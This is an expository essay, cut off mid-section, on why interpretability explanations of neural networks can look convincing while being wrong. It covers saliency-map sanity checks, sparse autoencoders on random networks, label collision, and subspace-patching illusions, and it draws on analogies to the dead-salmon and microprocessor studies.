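# When explanations of AI systems mislead: the limits of interpretability as evidence of safety

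## What an explanation of a neural network claims, and how it can look right and be wrong

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by training. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the outputs fit the training data. The finished network may translate or write code, but its builders cannot tell how it does so by reading the numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's use for AI safety, describes a gap between what networks can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

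In interpretability research, an explanation is any description of why a network behaves as it does, such as a coloured map over a photograph, a label on an internal component, a wiring diagram, or an English sentence. Each is a claim about the network's computation, and it can be false even when it is clear and convincing.

A neural network's weights are the numbers set by training. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from those weights and a particular input. A feature is a unit in the activations, or a direction (a fixed weighted mix of many units), that a researcher interprets as standing for a concept. Researchers look at directions because single units often respond to several unrelated concepts. An attribution is a score for how much one part of an input contributed to an output, and the scores for a whole picture or sentence make up a heat map.

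A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's activations alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers because they take a reading without changing the network. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. In an intervention, researchers deliberately change an activation and record the effect on the output. They might set the activation to zero or replace it with its value from a run on another input, which is called patching.

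These tools support different conclusions. A heat map indicates which parts of an input mattered, but not what the network did with them. A successful probe establishes that some information is present in the activations. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that information can be present without playing any part in the behaviour. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene in its computation.

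### Plausible and faithful

Most of this subject depends on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took from earlier writers and urged their colleagues to maintain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. It can have either property without the other. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component that developers have trained on human-written justifications to write a justification for each decision. These justifications will sound like something a person would write, but nothing in the component's training makes them reflect the computation behind the decision.

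A judge might receive a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believe that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since a judge given no explanation would at least know that the reasons were missing.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right can measure only its plausibility, because a person able to recognise the model's real reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't show whether they match the model's reasoning either, as a hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates. Suppose that a heat map highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation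 marks whenever it is wrong. Users will soon learn to distrust answers whose maps highlight punctuation, and their decisions will improve, even though every map is false by design and the highlighted text had nothing to do with any answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the thing it explains, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input where the two differ. One such counterexample does not make a method worthless. They ask for a way to say that an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. That seems right, though it makes the practical problem harder, because an investigator then has to measure how faithful an explanation is.

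### A test of understanding

If looking at an explanation cannot settle whether it is faithful, something has to be at risk when the explanation is wrong. A workable definition of understanding is therefore a test: an investigator understands a network's behaviour to the extent that the explanation predicts what the network does on inputs, and under interventions, that played no part in producing the explanation. (The understanding in question is the investigator's. Whether the network itself understands anything is a separate matter.)

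An example from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an early critique of the field's vagueness about its goals, shows what the test adds. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, a classifier trained on it might learn to label anything orange a basketball and still score well on further photographs from the collection. A heat map for one of its correct answers would look much the same whether the classifier had learned to detect basketballs or just orange things. Because the map highlights the ball, people would naturally conclude that the classifier recognises basketballs. More pictures of orange basketballs would not show which it had learned, but a picture of an orange traffic cone or a basketball recoloured blue would.

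*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this idea a more formal shape by treating an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the network in the network's place. Anyone who offers one then has to specify three things:

- which questions it should answer, and how much weight each one carries;
- which forms of explanation are admissible, such as circuits or probes;
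- how to measure the discrepancy between its answers and the network's.

The questions that an explanation of a neural network is meant to answer can include questions about interventions, such as "What would the output be if this activation had the value *v*?" An explanation can do well on questions about ordinary inputs and badly on questions about interventions, so a claim to have explained a network means little unless it specifies which questions the explanation is meant to answer.

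The definition above should be read as a minimum, because it is possible to predict a result without understanding it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a science of how training produces behaviour, treats the ability to predict and to intervene as a necessary sign of understanding but not a sufficient one. Someone could fit a curve to past training runs and forecast the next one without knowing what drives the result. Testing on new kinds of intervention makes success without understanding less likely but doesn't rule it out. An explanation that fails the test is flawed, however clear it is.

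### A dead salmon and a games chip

Neuroscience met these difficulties earlier, and two of its demonstrations are useful because the right answer was available in advance.

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports a brain scan of a dead fish. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must be feeling. They scanned it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which divides the scanned volume into small boxes, or voxels, and tracks a signal in each one that follows blood oxygen in a living brain. Software then tested each voxel separately for a difference between the signal during the photographs and the signal at rest. At a threshold of *p* < 0.001, which noise alone should pass about once in a thousand tests, 16 of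 the salmon's 8,064 voxels were significant. Several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity.

With 8,064 tests and a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, noise alone produces about eight false alarms on average. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, and the usual smoothing of the data blends them further, so the false alarms tend to form clusters that look like an active brain region. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate to 25 per cent.

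Researchers did publish fMRI analyses without correcting for multiple tests. In a later journal article under almost the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many studies had made the correction. In the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, 193 of 260 had, so about a quarter had not. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had. The fish study won an Ig Nobel prize, and a Scientific American blog post on the award, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credits it with changing how researchers think about such corrections. The study was persuasive because readers could be certain that the fish was not thinking about anyone's feelings. A similar map from a living volunteer would have looked like a finding, and a reader could not have told from the picture that it wasn't one.

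*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system that certainly lacks the relevant mechanism, such as a network with random weights. It also argues that the problem in AI is more fundamental than in the original salmon study, because a statistical correction removes the false result in that study but does not rule out either of two incompatible explanations that both fit the data.

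Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip that performs real computation and that engineers understand completely. Versions of it ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 switching transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the games as behaviours and the transistors as neurons, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience in turn.

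They knew what a good answer would look like, because undergraduates learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the parts that carry it out (such as the unit that does arithmetic), stores the result and starts again. What the methods returned was orderly and of a different kind altogether:

- Disabling transistors one at a time had no effect on any game in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In 186 cases it stopped exactly one game, which invites talk of a "Donkey Kong transistor". No such thing exists; the transistors implement simple operations like addition.
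- A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as some neurons in the visual system appear to do. None of the five that Jonas and Kording display is directly involved in setting that brightness.
- Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms that differed from place to place and resembled brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation and revealed almost nothing about the flow of information.
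- A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals did recover real quantities, among them the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These findings were correct, and they still gave little insight into how the chip processes anything.

The salmon's active voxels were noise, but anyone who repeated the chip analysis would find the same patterns, because the simulation is deterministic. The simulation also provided ample data, giving the state of every transistor at every moment. The error would lie in assuming that a pattern reveals a function. Hu and colleagues describe part of this error by distinguishing causal relevance from causal role. Breaking a part can show that a behaviour depends on it without showing what the part does. In zebra finches, for example, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds' song at once, while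 permanent damage to it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits further along.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their study has limits. A brain is not a processor, their simulated games barely got past starting up, and disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them. The study is therefore evidence against applying standard methods without a hypothesis, and weaker evidence against using them to test a specific one. Researchers can record and alter everything inside a neural network, as they can with the chip. But nobody has design documents for a network to check an explanation against, so a false explanation can go uncorrected for a long time.

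### The argument

Both demonstrations support a short argument about evidence:

1. Interpretability methods return readable structure whether or not that structure is faithful to the network's computation.
2. People judge explanations largely by how readable and convincing they are.
3. Readability alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Readability is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful if unfaithful explanations read well almost as often as faithful ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 per cent of faithful explanations read well and 80 per cent of unfaithful ones do. The ratio is about 1.2, so a reader who began at even odds should be only roughly 54 per cent confident after seeing a clear explanation. A method that produced gibberish whenever it failed to reflect the computation would have a much higher ratio, and its readability would be strong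 evidence. Premise 1 is therefore an empirical claim that has to be checked for each method. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on two popular families of methods, heat maps and pictures of what a unit responds to, in which compelling structure was only loosely connected to the computation.

Premise 2 describes habits, which can change. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous tests. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness among the field's main problems, along with the difficulty of telling an accurate explanation from a story people have imposed. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a finding that even experts trust explanations too readily. The conclusion does not apply to investigators who do run tests, because they are relying on something other than readability.

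Readable explanations can still be true and useful. A clear explanation is easier to test than a muddled one, and it may give investigators the hypotheses they need.

Explanations go wrong in three main ways. First, an explanation can describe an artefact, a structure produced by the method or the data rather than by the supposed mechanism, as with the salmon. Second, the evidence can be ambiguous, so that several incompatible explanations fit it, as when the heat map fitted a detector of either basketballs or the colour orange. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes some of this ambiguity to networks that contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so that more than one causal explanation is valid. Third, explanations can be under pressure to look good, because a person or a training process selects them for the impression they make. The component that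 learned to write human-sounding justifications did so under this pressure, without anyone needing to intend deception.

A wrong explanation matters more in safety work, where people often want to know that something dangerous is absent. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason to look inside models, since tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. However, a clear explanation with nothing alarming in it would look the same if the danger were there and the method had missed it.

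## Explanations found in networks with random weights

With a few lines of code, an engineer can replace a neural network's trained weights with random numbers. The network keeps its layers and connections and still computes activations from its inputs, but it has learned nothing, so any account of what it has learned must be false. Researchers call a comparison system of this kind a null model. Bennett and colleagues used a dead fish for the same purpose, because its brain contained nothing for their method to find. If a method returns much the same explanation from the random network as from the trained one, the explanation cannot depend on anything the trained network learned.

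Between 2018 and 2026, researchers applied this test, or a close variant, to heat maps, the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron, and the features of sparse autoencoders. Some randomised the network and others randomised part of the method, which affects what their results can establish.

### Heat maps before and after randomisation

A saliency map is a heat map over an image. By 2018 there were many methods for computing one, and researchers had often let visual appeal guide the design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the maps depended on the network at all.

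The simplest map shows the gradient: for each pixel, how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if the pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look noisy and diffuse, and several other methods build on them:

- Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients does something similar, but averages the gradient over a series of images that run from a blank baseline to the real picture.
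- Guided backpropagation works out the gradient layer by layer, from the output back to the image, and sets negative values to zero on the way.
- GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, deep in the network, which gives a coarse map of regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation to add fine detail.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, in 17 steps, starting at the output and continuing until no trained weights remained. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals, by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which is high when the pixels have a similar order of importance in both maps. They did the same with smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

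The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the weights did, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave a mixed result. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomization. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high if the signs of the scores were ignored. With the signs included, it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A person would have seen the same bird in the maps, even though randomization had changed which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it.

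A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels, reaching more than 95 per cent accuracy on their training images but doing no better than guessing on new ones. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if a map of a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Guided backpropagation's maps changed in this test but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, which would look reasonable to anyone who did not know the labels had been shuffled.

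Saliency maps can outline objects even when a network's weights are random, partly because the maps respond to edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a toy network that slides a single 3×3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's nine weights and on which of the nine filter positions around the pixel gave a positive result. Those results are the same throughout a uniform patch but vary near an edge, so the gradient changes there even if the filter is random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input also take outlines directly from the image, because a black background has a value of zero and the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues ran an ordinary edge detector, which involves no network or training, its output looked strikingly like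 some saliency maps. A viewer who already knows that the answer is "bird" can easily mistake a highlighted outline of a bird for the reason the network gave that answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later criticized the test, reporting that its results depend on the images. The study used pictures containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another trained to name the digit. On these pictures, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the test. An ordinary photograph of one object is a poor test case because an outline of the object and a true map of what the network used would look much the same. The 2018 failure therefore does not prove that guided backpropagation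 never reflects the network, though a viewer cannot tell when it does from a photograph of a single object.

Adebayo and colleagues also note that a random network's architecture alone can do useful image processing, such as removing noise. A saliency map that ignores the weights may therefore still carry information about the architecture, but it cannot help anyone who wants to know what the network learned.

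### Patterns along random directions

To explain part of a language model, an investigator can pick a neuron, run thousands of sentences through the model, and read the ones that activate the neuron most. If those sentences have something in common, the neuron seems to detect it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron.

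One neuron, number 221, responded to different patterns in different collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, it responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections could have labeled the neuron with confidence. Across four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

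To find out how much these patterns had to do with neurons, they compared three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction across all 768 numbers, and sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged every set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons (20 of 25), 82 per cent of the sets for random directions (27 of 33), and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences (4 of 29).

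The samples are small, but the gap between 14 per cent and 80 per cent is too large to be due to chance. The annotators were mostly seeing real patterns, but these had little to do with neurons, since random directions did just as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the model's geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, which is why the topic changes when the collection does. Some of the illusion also came from the annotators. One reported patterns in 56 per cent of the directions examined and another in 92 per cent.

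Unlike the networks in the randomisation tests for heat maps, BERT was fully trained here, and only the directions were random. Reading ten top sentences is a poor way to find meaningful directions, but BERT may still have them, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence that it does. They divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Chance alone would produce a steady trend about 1.7 per cent of the time in one collection of sentences, and almost never in the same direction in all four collections. About 1.6 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed the same steady trend in all four.

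### Sparse autoencoders and machine-written labels

Researchers now favour *superposition* as the explanation for why single neurons are hard to label. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that reading off one feature therefore also picks up traces of the others that overlap with it. This is less of a problem when only a few features are active at once, a condition that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on.

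An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Let *x* be an activation, a list of *n* numbers. The SAE's encoder converts it into a much longer list *z*, with *m* entries, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction *d* for each entry and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where *b* is a learned constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

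‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Some designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the *k* largest entries. In each case the entries of *z* are the SAE's features, and researchers hope that their directions line up with features the network uses. The objective doesn't require this, because it rewards sparse, accurate reconstructions whether or not the features are meaningful.

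An SAE can have tens of thousands of features or more, too many for people to label, so researchers use a language model. The model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "legal terminology". Researchers then test the description with another prompt. In *detection* scoring, a language model receives the description and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some words in the passages are marked, and the model predicts whether those are the words that activated the feature. The description scores higher when the predictions are more accurate.

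This is better than relying on an annotator's impression of ten sentences, because the description is tested by a prediction that can fail. But the prediction only covers when the feature is active, not where the feature came from or whether the network uses it.

### Describable features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the whole procedure on language models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions:

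- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random numbers in place of every weight, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (the embeddings are the table that turns each token, a word or part of a word, into numbers);
- the model as it stood at "step 0", before training began;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never produced the same input twice.

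Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and attempted the fuzzing test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The randomised models were also broadly closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

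The control makes this result much more informative than the overlap alone. If the scoring procedure gave high scores to everything, the control would have scored highly too. It did not, so the labels for the random networks were good in the sense that they predicted when the features were active. A random network contains many units and directions that respond consistently to, for example, one particular word, and a description of such a feature can be accurate. A high score is therefore not evidence that training put the feature there.

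Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why a network with random weights could have such tidy features. One is that the tidiness comes from language. Text is already sparse, because most words and topics are absent from most sentences, and random weights may preserve that sparsity. To see how this could work in a single layer, suppose that the input has the form *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of features and *D* assigns each one a direction. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions have changed, but the sparse list *z* is the same, and an SAE could in principle recover it.

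The other hypothesis is that random layers create sparse structure or amplify it. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data, structured data and pure noise, through a small random network and found that SAEs could afterwards describe both almost equally sparsely. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through random layers.

Heap and colleagues leave open which hypothesis explains most of the effect in full-sized random models, and how damaging the result is depends on which one does. If the first is right, an SAE on a random network is detecting real structure in the text, and one could argue that it interprets the network's simple computation faithfully. If the second is right, some of the structure is a by-product of passing numbers through layers, much like the rhythms that Jonas and Kording recorded on their games chip. On either hypothesis,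 the score cannot show whether the network learned the structure or had it without learning.

Trained networks also appear to contain more than random ones do. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent things more abstract than individual words. In the random models most features stayed tied to one token or a few at every depth. A wide spread does not prove abstraction by itself, because features in the noise control had a wide spread too. Features that score well and also respond to many different words are better candidates for something learned, but the average label score does not separate them from the rest.

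The gap between trained and random models also depends on model size. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer models in which label scores effectively separated trained from random networks. The gap narrowed as the Pythia models grew, which is a problem for using these scores on large models, though the largest model in the study had 6.9 billion parameters. Another group found SAEs considerably better at extracting structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that words are.

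### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the other half of the set-up. They kept the language model as it was and interfered with the SAE, against a background of disappointing results for SAEs on practical tasks. Three restricted designs served as baselines:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions are random and never change, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
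- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- In the *frozen encoder*, random weights fix the patterns that each feature responds to, and training can adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues compared these with normally trained SAEs on two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. To score interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 200 features, and a second copy used the label to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. The probing test measured how well a probe could detect a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the single most relevant feature. For the editing test, they swapped feature values between pairs such as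 "Paris" and "Tokyo", then checked whether the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

In the headline comparison, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They score 0.69 on probing, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.72. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the baselines perform, because it combines scores from different baselines. The full results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma show the pattern. Explained variance, in the first column of scores, is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

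| SAE on Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly equals the trained SAE on probing but falls well behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across both language models, full training beat the restricted versions by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so it is too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. Still, guessing would score 0.50 on the probing test, so a dictionary of random directions kept roughly 87 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this largely to the size of the dictionaries.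 The Gemma dictionaries have 73,728 entries, enough that some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The baselines may be less random than they sound. Each one freezes or restricts part of the SAE and trains the rest on activations from a real language model, so its features can still respond to things the model learned. The frozen decoder's best probing scores came from directions drawn to match the statistics of the real activations.

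The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out close alignment but allows partial alignment, because a direction at 0.8 to its starting point can be at 0.6 to a perpendicular target. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. With the limit at 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 to such a target, probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Most of the performance remained, which supports their main point better than the headline comparison does.

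Some of the baselines' labels were as appealing as any from a trained SAE. The best-scoring features included ones for expressions about future events and deadlines, and for words for kindness and other good qualities in people. A reader who saw only those labels and their scores would have no reason to suspect that much of the SAE was random.

### Recovering features that someone put there

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with an SAE's dictionary, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from a known list. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying strengths. They then trained four current SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size of 3,200 and the correct target of 20 active features, neither of which an investigator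 would know for a real model.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 71 per cent, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. This follows from the objective, because ignoring a feature that appears in one activation in 300,000 adds almost nothing to an SAE's average error. But a safety investigator may be looking for a mechanism that operates on rare inputs.

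In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three methods recovered almost none but still explained about two-thirds of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, reconstructed the activations reasonably well with a dictionary that closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

TopK's success is the best argument against the pessimistic reading of these experiments, because it shows that an SAE can find true features when the data fit its assumptions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to settle on. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

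They doubt that this strength carries over to language models, because on real activations the frozen versions of TopK again scored close to the trained one. That inference goes too far, because if the standard scores do not distinguish a good dictionary from a partly random one, similar scores are no evidence that the trained dictionary is bad. It remains unknown how many real features TopK finds in a language model.

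### One label for many features

A label that correctly describes a learned feature may not distinguish it from other features. In the preprint *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, the independent researcher McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features across 18 layers.

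The loss can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one feature among 722 takes about 9.5 bits. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average, and the loss of the other 2.85 leaves a reader choosing among the equivalent of seven features. The experts' notes show that features with the same label differed. For instance, some "plural nouns" features responded mainly in algebra or scientific writing, and others helped to predict words such as "are" and "were".

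The exact rate is not a reliable guide to other collections, because nearly all of the most common labels in this one concern singular and plural, or gender, a narrow area where overlap was likely. McCann argues that different features must share machine-written labels at least as often, but did not measure this. Whatever the rate, two features that respond to the same passages and have the same label receive the same score, so the score cannot show that the label fits both. McCann proposes asking a language model to use a feature's label to distinguish passages that activate that feature from passages that activate a close neighbour, but has not yet tried this.

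Some scoring formulas favour vague labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a neuron that responds only to pictures of cats and dogs. If a score measures the share of the neuron's top pictures that fit the label, "animal" does as well as the correct answer, "pet", because every cat and dog is an animal. A score that measures the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron favours narrow labels instead, and gives "dog" a perfect score because every picture of a dog activates the neuron.

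Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two checks. One makes the record of where a concept appears much too narrow, and the other makes it much too broad. A sound measure's score should drop in both cases, but only 5 of the 18 measures they examined did so reliably. The area under the ROC curve, which Heap and colleagues use to report their fuzzing results, was among those that failed. A more discriminating measure might therefore separate trained from random networks better.

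### What a high score can support

High scores on the tests of feature quality that researchers use most do not show that an SAE has recovered features a network learned, though people often infer this from them. Readability has much the same weakness. Labels scored about as well in large models with random weights as in trained ones, and dictionaries of nearly random directions did only slightly worse on probing. An SAE could also reconstruct well while missing more than nine-tenths of the true features.

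These results do not refute the claim that SAEs sometimes find real features, and neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues say that they do. Adebayo and colleagues were similarly careful about heat maps. A method can return a true explanation in one case and an empty one in another, with equal scores. The score then cannot distinguish the two, but it does not show that the method always fails.

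An SAE's score is better evidence when reported with the score of a random baseline trained on the same data, because the difference between them is the part that learning might explain. In these studies the differences were often small, but they were consistent on some measures, and the trained models' features became less tied to single words in deeper layers. Even a large difference would not establish whether the network uses the features. That requires an intervention.

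## Interventions that succeed without finding the mechanism

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes causal methods as the field's response to a weakness of probes and sparse autoencoders, which is that many different models fit the same data. If researchers change part of the activations and the output changes as their explanation predicts, they have evidence that this part can affect the behaviour. A correlation cannot provide that evidence. But an intervention can also succeed through a pathway that the network does not ordinarily use.

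### Patching one direction

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers patch a component by saving its activation on the first prompt, then substituting it for the component's activation while the model runs on the second. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

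A component can hold thousands of numbers and carry many features at once, so researchers wanted a finer tool. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores each feature along a direction in its activations, or in a small set of directions. If so, it should be possible to patch one direction and leave the rest alone. Let *a* be the activation from the first sentence, *b* the activation from the second, and *v* a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

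b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v

where *v·a* measures how far *a* extends along *v*. The patch copies that one quantity from the first run and keeps everything at right angles to *v* as it was in the second.

Subspace activation patching replaces an activation's component along a direction *v* with the component from another input's activation. For this to change the output in the intended way, the two activations must differ along *v*, and changing the activation along *v* must be able to affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that these two properties can come from two unrelated parts of the network, so a successful patch does not establish that *v* stores the feature being studied.

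The smallest example Makelov and colleagues give is a network that copies its input. From an input *x* it computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and then adds twice the second value to the third, so the output is *x*. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

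We now patch an input of 1 with an input of 3 along the direction (1, 1, 0). Their hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). The direction scaled to length 1 is (1, 1, 0)/√2, and the two activations differ along it by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0). The hidden values become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The patch leaves the third value at 1. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first value, which the output ignores, and uses it to change the second, which is zero for every real input. Patching either of these two values alone would have left the output at 1. The patch still seems to have found where the network stores its input, because overwriting the third value with 3 would have given the same output.

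### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Its attention heads move information between words, and its MLP layers process each word's information separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running total that later components take as input.

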